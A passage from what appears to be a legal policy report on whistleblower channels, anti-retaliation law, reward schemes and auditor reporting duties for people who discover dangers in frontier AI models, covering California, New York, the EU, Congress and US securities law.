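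The other California body is the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It has to review only the developers' reports. A's failed test was not such an incident, and SB 53 does not list the office among the recipients of warnings about catastrophic risk. As LawAI notes, A could still report a violation to the office, because California's general whistleblower law protects such reports to any government agency. The office has no clear power to make a developer change anything.

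According to a January 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the office had posted contact details but had not yet released its official reporting system. Someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how to implement SB 53, has since joined the office's staff.

A could instead choose a federal authority. Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify which agencies qualify, or whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The second ambiguity should not hurt A, because the US attorney general is a federal authority. LawAI says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, which is the harder problem. A might take the result to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could warn electricity companies but has no power to make the developer withdraw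 the model.

### New York's call for AI whistleblowers

New York has sought reports more actively. On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* quotes her office as asking about "unsafe and illegal conduct that may put New Yorkers at risk", although James herself asked for information about technologies "violating the law".

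The difference matters because her powers depend on violations. A legal summary on Mondaq lists the laws she could use: the RAISE Act from January 2027, a state law on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and her general civil authority. She can read a report about a danger that breaks no law, and it may help her find a violation. But none of these laws clearly lets her stop a release just because the model is dangerous.

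In November, New York Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to the rest of her office. Crowell & Moring expects the unit to make state enforcement more coordinated (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The unit was still looking for attorneys later that month (The Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026), so a technical report sent then might have waited some time for someone qualified to read it.

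Section 740 usually protects a New York worker's report to a public body only if the worker first made a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The law waives this step in some cases, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public. A, who works in California, can use the portal but has less protection when doing so. SB 53 does not list another state's attorney general as a recipient. California's general law refers to "a government or law enforcement agency", which may include another state's attorney general, but it would protect A only for reporting a violation.

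### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, runs the channel that best suits A's information. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to those providers. They can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. Officials can then ask for missing details through a secure inbox, and the person can answer without identifying themselves, which makes an anonymous report more useful than a single anonymous phone call.

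eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. It also encrypts reports and limits which of its own staff can read them.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) lists contractors among the intended users, so B could probably use the tool too. An independent researcher with no professional link to the developer is worse off, because the AI Office's separate complaints tool for the public is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A third channel covers those duties, but only companies that build their own products on the model can use it.

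The AI Office can do more with a report than any of the American bodies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the AI Act also lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. This comes close to a power to act on danger alone, so someone who believes a model is dangerous but cannot name the article the provider breached still has a reason to write to the AI Office.

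The European Commission started using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act soon after they took effect. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its staff is small for this work; the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

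Ganz and Koch think American insiders may turn to this tool if their own government offers no expert alternative. In Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Koch compares it to US regulators' practice of accepting tips from abroad, although they can do little to protect the sender. Likewise, the AI Office could act on A's report if the developer offers the model in the EU, but it could not protect A's job in California. The AI Office is not a federal authority under SB 53, and it is doubtful whether a foreign body counts as a "government agency" under California's general law. A could rely only on anonymity, and the few people who know about the test could still guess who sent the report.

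Neither New York nor the Commission appears to have published a count of AI reports, so outsiders can't yet tell how much people use these channels. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and the governor anonymised yearly totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. A low total could mean either that there were few dangers or that staff were afraid to report them.

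### Congress

Congress can investigate any subject on which it might legislate, even if no law has been broken. Its committees can call witnesses, subpoena documents and publish what they find. They cannot order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and a member who does not chair a committee usually cannot issue a subpoena alone.

Former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta used this route in September 2024, when they testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about safety and the pressure on people who speak out. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, told senators that "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", according to San Francisco Public Press. All four witnesses had left their companies, and current staff have more to lose. Until S. 1792 or a similar bill becomes law, A cannot be sure that SB 53 treats a member of Congress as a federal authority.

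Confidentiality also depends heavily on the member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so a senator could read A's report aloud in a hearing and the developer could not sue the senator. This gives a whistleblower some leverage over a company that ignores everyone else, but A should agree in advance how the office will use the report. Few members have staff who could judge the technical evidence, so the office would probably have to share A's confidential information with an outside expert.

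### Going public

SB 53 does not protect people who report a risk to the public. LawAI notes that the law makes no express exception even for imminent danger. Companies' fear of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets is a reason to limit what people may publish, but it is a weaker reason to deny all protection to someone whom every authority has ignored.

Under Article 15 of the EU directive, someone who has reported to an authority may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in duly justified cases. Someone who reports only to their employer and then calls a newspaper does not meet this condition.

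Suppose A works in Dublin, reasonably believes that the developer breached the AI Act, and writes to the AI Office the day after the model's release. If three months pass without any response, A can probably publish. If the office has demanded the test records within that time, it has arguably taken appropriate action, even if the model is still on sale and A thinks the office is too slow, because the action does not have to have solved the problem.

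A might not have to wait, because the directive waives the requirement to report to an authority first when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. Under this exception, as under the *Chambers* test, A has a stronger argument now that the public can use the model than A had before its release.

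The directive also doesn't require the report if it would be pointless or bring retaliation, but A would find either harder to show. The directive's examples of when a report would be pointless are when someone may hide or destroy evidence and when an authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. Understaffing is not one of the examples, and a court would probably expect A to try an understaffed authority first. The AI Office's anonymous inbox also makes it harder to argue that reporting there would bring retaliation.

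### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The most serious objection to wide reporting rights is that reporting a danger may spread it. A test log could include the instructions that got past a model's safeguards and the steps the model used to break into a simulated grid, and an attacker could use both. The objection gets stronger as models get more capable, because the evidence of a dangerous ability may itself be usable in an attack.

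Secure channels and recipients with security clearances can reduce this risk. US intelligence staff, for example, can take a classified complaint to an inspector general who is cleared to read it, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI law could also name cleared recipients who use encrypted systems, and require them to record who opened each report.

SB 53 only partly limits who can read reports. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on developers' internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know, but it sets no such rule for employees' reports to the attorney general, even though these could easily contain the same information. The AI Office limits internal access to reports, but an archive of unfixed AI vulnerabilities would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

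A can reduce the danger by reporting in stages. The first message needs only the date of the test, what the model achieved, and the fact that the safety report omits it. Officials can ask for the log once they have shown that they can store it safely. A public statement could be limited to the same facts as the first message. Attackers would still learn that the model was worth trying, which is a real drawback, but not how to get past the safeguards.

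Strict limits on recipients have a drawback, because the few people with clearances may not understand the evidence. The independent expert organisation proposed in the Right to Warn letter would help, but SB 53 does not list one as a recipient. Ganz and Koch say that charities such as AIWI offer whistleblowers free legal and technical advice. But the trade-secret immunity would not protect A for showing the log to an engineer who could check A's reading of it.

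## Proving retaliation, and what a whistleblower can recover

A whistleblower law gives a dismissed person a claim against the employer but rarely prevents the dismissal. Anyone deciding whether to report a danger therefore needs to know how hard that claim is to win and how much it pays. In this section's example, A tells both a supervisor and the SEC that the developer's safety report misled investors, and the developer dismisses A six weeks later.

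The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best guide here because SB 53 and S. 1792 use essentially the same test of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley would cover A only if the developer were a public company, so we will also assume that for now.

### What the worker has to prove

The leading case is that of Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to write it independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint. As the dissent in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) recounts, the trial judge told the jury that Murray had to prove four things, each by a preponderance of the evidence (meaning that it was more likely than not):

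1. He did something that the Act protects.
2. UBS knew about it.
3. UBS took action against him, in this case by firing him.
4. His protected activity was a contributing factor in the firing.

The second element is harder to prove for people who report anonymously. If A had used only the developer's anonymous channel, A would have to prove that somebody had worked out who sent the report, perhaps by showing that a manager had searched the access logs for the test. A signed memo to a supervisor avoids this problem.

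It can also be unclear who counts as "the company." Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person with the final decision or anyone who contributed to it, even by failing to defend him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his complaints had affected the decision because of them. On that approach, a research director who knows about A's report cannot escape the law by having an unaware personnel manager sign the letter.

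The third element covers more than dismissal. The Act also forbids an employer to demote, suspend, threaten or harass a worker, or otherwise discriminate against them in their terms of employment. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), the company had told an accountant's colleagues that he was the one who had gone to the SEC, and they began to avoid him. A federal appeals court held that exposing him was itself retaliation. If a developer took A off the safety team or excluded A from a sale of company shares, that would probably meet this element too.

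### *Murray v. UBS* and the contributing-factor test

Under the contributing-factor test, the report need only have played some part in the employer's action. A meets this test even if the developer had other reasons for the dismissal and would have called them more important.

UBS argued that Murray also had to prove retaliatory intent, meaning something like ill will towards him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed in 2022 and threw out the jury's verdict in his favour. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). It held that an employer breaks the law if it treats a worker worse because of a protected report, even if no one bears the worker a grudge. At an AI developer, a manager who likes A may sincerely believe that the company can no longer trust A with secret work after A has written to the SEC, but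 dismissing A for that reason is still retaliation.

When the case went back, Murray lost on a question the Supreme Court had left open. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 the Second Circuit held, by two votes to one, that this was too loose, because the report "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision". The majority gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected the firing in some way, but it may have played no part in the decision to fire. Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, writing that no reasonable juror would have understood the instruction that way, and that the jury's note showed it was thinking about the decision itself.

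Pérez seems to have the stronger argument about what this jury thought. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had ever seen, and the wording of an instruction is most likely to matter in a close case.

Outside the Second Circuit, the looser definition is common. According to Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight federal appeals courts had adopted it, and the Second Circuit's list of cases includes one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit answered that only three of the cases Murray cited had applied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A would still prefer to sue in San Francisco rather than in New York, where the stricter definition applies.

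The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025 (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). The trial judge then ordered a full retrial (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026). Three weeks later, 14 years after Murray first sued, UBS told the judge that it had agreed in principle to settle (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

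### The employer's defence

Once the worker has proved the four elements, the employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This is a much higher standard than the worker has to meet. The Supreme Court described the test as comparing the whistleblower with an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

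UBS said it had fired Murray in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, which was plausible because layoffs can include whistleblowers too. But Murray's supervisor had recommended removing him soon after giving him a strong review, and the jury did not accept that UBS would have fired him anyway.

A's developer would have a stronger defence if A had copied the test archive onto a personal drive. It could produce its security policy and the records of other people it had dismissed for copying files, and argue that it would have dismissed A even if A had never contacted the SEC. The defence would be weaker if the developer had only warned others for doing the same.

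### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch. She had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

If she sued under a law with a contributing-factor test, she could easily show that the company knew of her concerns and fired her, but she would find it harder to show that the law protected those concerns. Harm to children from a product is not securities fraud, and it usually falls outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. She might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and show that she reasonably suspected a violation of some other law.

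The timing suggests a connection, but a genuine complaint about her could have arrived in the same few weeks. A court would ask when the male employee complained, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and whether anyone who had argued with her over the launch took part in the decision. It would also ask how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same conduct. OpenAI holds most of the records needed to answer these questions, and she would probably need to bring a legal claim to get them.

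Both sides could be partly right. Managers might have received a real complaint and acted on it more readily because she had become a nuisance. She would then pass the contributing-factor test, and the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI could prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. That fairly describes what outsiders can establish, but a court that found her concerns protected would put the heavier burden on the company.

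### From the Labor Department to federal court

A must complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, before taking a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* states that the complaint must be filed within 180 days. The period usually starts when the employer tells the worker about the decision, not on their last day at work. If the developer told A on 1 March, A would have until 28 August.

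OSHA investigates the claim and, if it finds reasonable cause to believe it, can order the employer to take the worker back immediately. That order is supposed to stay in force while the employer appeals, but in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) the Second Circuit refused to enforce one. After OSHA issues its findings, either side has 30 days to appeal and can request a full hearing before an administrative law judge, according to an OSHA fact sheet. The losing side can then appeal to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, and after that to a federal appeals court.

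If the department has issued no final order 180 days after the complaint, the worker may move the claim to a federal district court and ask for a jury. National Law Review's *Litigating SOX Whistleblower Claims* notes that in federal court the worker can add other claims that allow punitive damages, which the Act does not.

Because A also wrote to the SEC before the dismissal, A might have a second claim under the Dodd-Frank Act. That law lets workers go straight to court, gives them up to six years to sue and doubles their back pay. It also covers private companies. However, it does not use the contributing-factor test, and since *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) it has protected only people who reported to the SEC, not just to a supervisor, before the employer retaliated.

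### California, the Senate bill and the EU

| Law or bill | First step | Time limit | Worker must prove | Employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Complaint to OSHA | 180 days | The report contributed to the punishment | It would have acted anyway (clear and convincing evidence) |
| SB 53 | Lawsuit | Probably three years | Same | Same, for "legitimate, independent reasons" |
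| S. 1792 (pending) | Complaint to the Labor Department | Apparently 90 days | Same | Same |
| EU directive | Set by national law | Set by national law | They reported, then suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds |

Under S. 1792, a worker could lose the right to sue years before the bill's deadline for lawsuits. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing a federal lawsuit within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of the worker discovering the key facts if that is later, but never after ten years. But the worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department and waiting 180 days. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint and instead adopts the procedure of a whistleblower law for airline workers. The Vermont Department of Labor's *Your Rights as a Whistleblower* lists the deadline under that law as 90 days. If courts read the bill literally,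 A would have to complain by 30 May and would lose the right to sue by missing that date, even if the time limits for a lawsuit had not passed. Congress could prevent this by giving workers 180 days to complain, as it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

SB 53 is quicker because a worker can go directly to court. Under its text on FindLaw, the worker must show that "an activity proscribed by this section" contributed to the punishment. The drafters presumably meant protected activity, since the section proscribes retaliation. They seem to have copied the error from California's general whistleblower law, which courts have applied sensibly despite it.

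California also lets covered employees seek a temporary or preliminary injunction, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated could put A back in the job while the case continues. For someone whose visa or equity depends on staying employed, early reinstatement could be worth more than a larger award years later. Gitau and colleagues want similar relief in S. 1792. The bill would already let the Labor Department order early reinstatement, but only after investigating.

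Under a second California rule, set by a separate law (SB 497), courts presume that an employer retaliated if it punished a worker within 90 days of certain protected activity, though the employer can rebut this. The developer dismissed A after six weeks, so the presumption would help A if A had reported illegal conduct. It is less clear whether the presumption covers a report under SB 53 about a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 doesn't repeat the presumption. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding the same presumption to S. 1792.

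The EU directive goes further and has no 90-day limit. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. National law decides how strong the employer's proof must be, so a developer with good records may still win.

### What A could recover

AI staff often receive about half their pay in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic was about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose A earned a salary of $280,000 and had $1.12 million of unvested equity, due to vest evenly over four years. After the dismissal, A takes a university job at $130,000 and wins the case two years later.

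A has lost $560,000 in salary and earned $260,000 elsewhere, which leaves a loss of $300,000. Another $560,000 of equity would have vested in those two years. The table shows the award for these losses, excluding interest, legal fees and damages for distress. It assumes that the court deducts the university salary before any doubling.

| Law or bill | If the court ignores the equity | If the equity counts as back pay or damages |
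|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $300,000 | $860,000 |
| SB 53 | $300,000 | $860,000 |
| S. 1792 (pending) | $600,000 | $1.72 million |
| EU directive, if A worked in the EU | $300,000 | $860,000 |

S. 1792 requires the employer to pay double back pay but does not define the term. A court might also double only the lost salary and treat the equity as ordinary damages, which would give A $1.16 million. Gitau and colleagues call the case law thin and contested. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California appeals court held under state law that stock options are not wages. That ruling would not bind a court reading a federal statute, but an employer would cite it. The equity is also hard to value if the developer is private and its shares have no market price.

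Gitau and colleagues suggest that remedies without equity cover only 20 to 30% of the real loss. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they would cover 35% of A's loss, or 21% if A never went back and so also lost the remaining $560,000 of equity. Under S. 1792, the doubled salary alone would cover 70% of the two-year loss, so the bill is better on this point than its critics imply, though A would still not recover the full loss.

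Reinstatement matters so much because it should restart vesting. Sarbanes-Oxley and S. 1792 both provide for reinstatement with the seniority the worker would have had. But few people want to return to managers they have sued, and a developer could take A back and give A nothing important to do. A court can award future pay instead, but it doesn't have to. Proskauer's *Second Circuit SOX Whistleblower Claims Require Retaliatory Intent* breaks down Murray's award into $653,300 of back pay, $250,000 for non-economic harm and no future pay.

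All four regimes give workers some way to recover legal costs. This is essential because legal bills can exceed what a worker wins. Murray's came to $1.77 million, according to Claims Journal (2025), nearly twice his award and more than A could win under any row of the table. But an employer normally pays only if the worker wins. Murray lost the fee award along with the verdict, so a lawyer who takes such a case without charging the client takes a large risk.

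None of these awards restores A's right to live in the United States. Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer, and a dismissed worker on the common H-1B visa usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending.

### What retaliation costs the employer

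A developer may see $860,000 as a small price for keeping other staff quiet. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that one company might spend on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01% of that amount.

California's general whistleblower law adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which has gone to the employee since 2024. LawAI contrasts this with the maximum of $1 million per violation for other breaches of SB 53. A large developer could face a penalty 100 times greater for publishing a misleading safety report than for firing the person who exposed it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's "large" category, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

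S. 1792 has no civil penalty. Gitau and colleagues would add one of up to 1% of worldwide yearly revenue, along with prison terms for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate. A penalty tied to revenue would at least be large enough for a company to notice. The criminal proposal is harder to defend as drafted, because it raises the maximum sentence from one year to five whenever the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger, and ordinary AI cases would often involve such a report.

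### The gaps that advocates named in August 2026

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues supported the federal bills but named three gaps in them. The first is that the bills leave gag clauses in place, which can deter people who have not yet spoken. The SEC has a rule against such clauses, and one company paid $18 million under it in the 2024 fiscal year.

S. 1792 also leaves out unpaid testers. An academic who tests a model for free has no claim if the developer cuts off access in retaliation, and doubling back pay would not help, because the developer paid no wages. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and letting them go directly to court if the Labor Department is the wrong place for their complaint. That would help B and invited testers, but probably not an independent researcher who uses the public product.

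The last gap concerns equity. Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence that would expressly make taking back equity a form of retaliation. This would have covered the threat to Daniel Kokotajlo, whose units had already vested. It would not clearly help A, who loses unvested equity simply because the job ends. To cover that loss, Congress would need to pass the separate amendment by Gitau and colleagues, which counts equity as part of back pay.

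### The SEC's awards

The SEC also pays people for information, even if nobody has retaliated against them. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30% of the money the authorities collect.

The whistleblower must be an individual who volunteers original information before an authority asks for it. They do not have to work for the company, and they can stay anonymous at first if a lawyer files for them. B could therefore qualify, but B's firm could not.

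Auditors face extra limits on SEC awards because their clients already pay them to find problems. An auditor who could earn millions from a tip might be tempted to save a finding for the SEC instead of telling the client. The SEC's rules generally exclude awards for information that people learned through compliance or internal audit work, whether as employees or at an outside firm. The rules also limit when accountants can receive an award for reporting a client's violation that they learned of during an audit required by securities law.

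Compliance staff and internal auditors can still qualify if, for example, they reported the problem to a supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer and then waited at least 120 days. They can also qualify if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had ignored an internal report.

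These rules could treat B and an AI auditor differently. B tests what a model can do, which is arguably not compliance work. A firm that the developer hires to audit its compliance with SB 53 looks much more like an outside compliance auditor, so the firm's staff might have to wait the 120 days, even though a model could reach the public well before then.

### What an AI award scheme would need

The SEC can reward A only if the developer broke securities law. A separate reward scheme for AI would need fines large enough to share with whistleblowers. S. 1792 imposes no fines. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, which would not meet a threshold like the SEC's because sanctions must exceed that amount. Even without the threshold, a 30% award would be at most $300,000, about a quarter of the unvested equity that A stands to lose. The EU AI Act's fines of up to 3% of worldwide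 turnover could support large awards, but the Act offers no reward.

Even if fines were larger, a scheme that pays only a percentage of them would give A a reason to wait while the danger grew. If A reports the failed test before release and the developer repairs the safeguards, nobody may have broken a law, so there is no fine and A gets nothing. If A waits until the developer has released the model with a misleading safety report, there may be a fine to share.

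Legislators could instead pay fixed awards from a public fund for warnings that lead an authority to act. The authority would need enough expertise to tell a valuable warning from a routine test result, and rules to stop safety staff from collecting a bonus for each fault they are already paid to find. As another incentive, Gitau and colleagues suggest making an employer that retaliates release the worker's unvested equity early. That would cost taxpayers nothing and could be worth $1.12 million to A, but it would not help B, who has no equity in the developer.

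## Auditors who have a legal duty to report

The law requires some auditors to report what they find to an authority. This duty is a burden, but it also protects them, because a client gains little by replacing an auditor with another who has the same duty. Confidentiality clauses are also less of a threat, because courts generally do not enforce a promise to break the law.

A legal duty to report changes what the auditor's managers want. If the firm could lose its licence for staying silent, even a manager afraid of losing the client would want the auditor to write the finding down and send it. Legislators can also give the auditor immunity from lawsuits over the report.

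People who audit company accounts have had legal duties to report for decades. California, Illinois and members of Congress have now written rules for AI audits, but most of those rules don't include such a duty.

### Section 10A, step by step

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies to accounting firms that audit companies with reporting obligations to the SEC. Under the text in U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, every such audit must include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting certain illegal acts. If the auditor finds signs of one, the process runs as follows:

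1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and what it could cost the company, including fines and damages. Any breach of law counts at this stage, even if it hardly affects the accounts.
2. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
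3. If the company does not put things right, the auditor may have to report its conclusions directly to the full board.
4. The board must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor has not received that copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It can resign instead of staying on, but it must still send the report.

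The third step has three conditions, which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Audit requirements* reproduces. The illegal act must materially affect the company's financial statements. Senior management and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.

Under the text in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), if the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until Tuesday to notify the SEC, and the auditor has until Wednesday if the company does nothing. The notice goes to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. According to the rule on FindLaw, a company may send it by any means as long as it arrives on time.

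Section 10A also bars private lawsuits against the accounting firm over any finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC. The bar applies even if the auditor was wrong or did not act in good faith. It does not clearly cover what the auditor told management earlier, and it does not stop investors from suing over a careless audit. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send a report.

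Auditors rarely reach the last step. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted about 30 reports in roughly the first seven years. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of a later SEC notice, also calls them rare. It cites the SEC's estimate that the extra paperwork takes all companies combined five hours a year, which is enough time for only a handful of notices.

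The low number of reports has two plausible explanations, and the count alone cannot distinguish between them. A company can stop the process at any point by fixing the problem, so the threat of a report may be enough to get most problems fixed. Alternatively, because every deadline depends on the auditor first reaching a conclusion, auditors who want to keep a client may delay reaching one.

Section 10A would probably not help in the invented case, even if the developer were a public company and its accountants learned of the failed test. The misleading safety report may be illegal under SB 53, so the accountants would have to tell management about it. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just counts as "large" and much less for the biggest companies. The accountants would have to go to the board only if they expected much larger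 costs, perhaps from investors' lawsuits. That threshold is based on harm to the company's accounts, so a danger to the power grid counts only if it would cost the company money.

### The European and British rules

The EU's audit regulation, which took effect in 2016, covers the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. Under Article 7, an auditor who suspects fraud or another irregularity must tell the company and invite it to investigate. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authority responsible for investigating such matters.

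Article 12 is stricter than Section 10A because the auditor does not have to wait for the company to fail to act. The auditor must promptly tell the company's supervisor about anything that may involve a material breach of the rules governing its business, or that may threaten its ability to keep operating. A supervisor can therefore learn that a bank is in danger of collapse even if the bank has broken no law. Article 12 is the better model for AI because a developer can also create a serious danger without breaking the law.

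Both articles protect an auditor who reports in good faith from any claim that the report breached a contract or a legal duty of confidentiality. The EU's separate directive on bank supervision also frees the auditor from all liability for such a report. The auditor must tell the bank's management at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. European legislators first adopted such rules in 1995, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, whose managers had hidden huge losses and frauds for years.

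Britain permits auditors of financial firms to report to regulators and, in some cases, requires them to. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an auditor breaches no obligation by giving a regulator information in good faith, as long as the auditor reasonably believes that the regulator needs it for its work. Treasury regulations list cases in which the auditor must report, including breaches that may be of material significance to the regulator. An auditor who is unsure whether this duty applies can still report under the Act's permission. Britain also kept an amended version of the EU's audit regulation when it left the EU.

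None of these rules applies to people who test AI models. The EU's AI Act itself does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an auditor.

### California's registered AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls them the first state regulation of who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

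AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" to register. Such an audit checks the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The ban on unregistered audits starts on 1 January 2029, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An executive order that Newsom signed nine days after the law brings the registry forward to 2027, though the Mondaq commentary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

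The independence rules cover the usual ways in which an auditor might favour a client:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control or an assessment that it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client in the past 12 months.
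- People working on the audit may not look for or accept a job with the client while they take part in it.

The last rule is weaker than it was in earlier drafts. The state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tightened the bill's limits on movement between auditors and their clients, and drafts banned an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The signed law lets an auditor take such a job the day after the audit ends.

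The auditor gives its report to the client. The report must include the results, the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. An auditor who could not see the cyber test results would have to say so, but only to the company that withheld them. The state receives no copy, although the auditor must keep its records for ten years.

AB 1405 neither requires nor forbids an auditor to tell an authority about a danger, and it gives no immunity to an auditor who does. Earlier drafts banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but legislators removed the ban and its exceptions before the bill passed. Whether an auditor may disclose a danger is therefore left to the contract, which the developer's lawyers will usually draft. Accountants who do AI audits must also follow their profession's code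 of conduct, which generally forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information without consent unless a law or a court requires it. A statutory duty to report would have satisfied that exception.

AB 1405 gives an auditor's own staff only narrow protection. A registered auditor may not stop an employee from going to California's attorney general or Labor Commissioner, or from using the registry's misconduct channel, and may not retaliate against an employee who does. This applies only if the employee reasonably believes the auditor has broken AB 1405. The law does not protect an employee for reporting that a client's model is dangerous.

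An employee can sometimes report the same facts in a way that the law does cover. Suppose a registered firm finds the omitted test and its manager deletes the finding from the audit report to please the developer. AB 1405 requires the report to contain the audit's results, so the firm has broken the law and an employee may report the deletion. If the manager leaves the finding in and the developer ignores it, the firm has complied, and the employee would have to rely on Section 1102.5, which protects reports that someone broke a law.

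### California's verification organisations

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as IVOs, a name the FRONTIER Act also uses for its own verifiers. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the agency still has to write the criteria. The executive order moved the deadline for writing them from January 2028 to May 2027.

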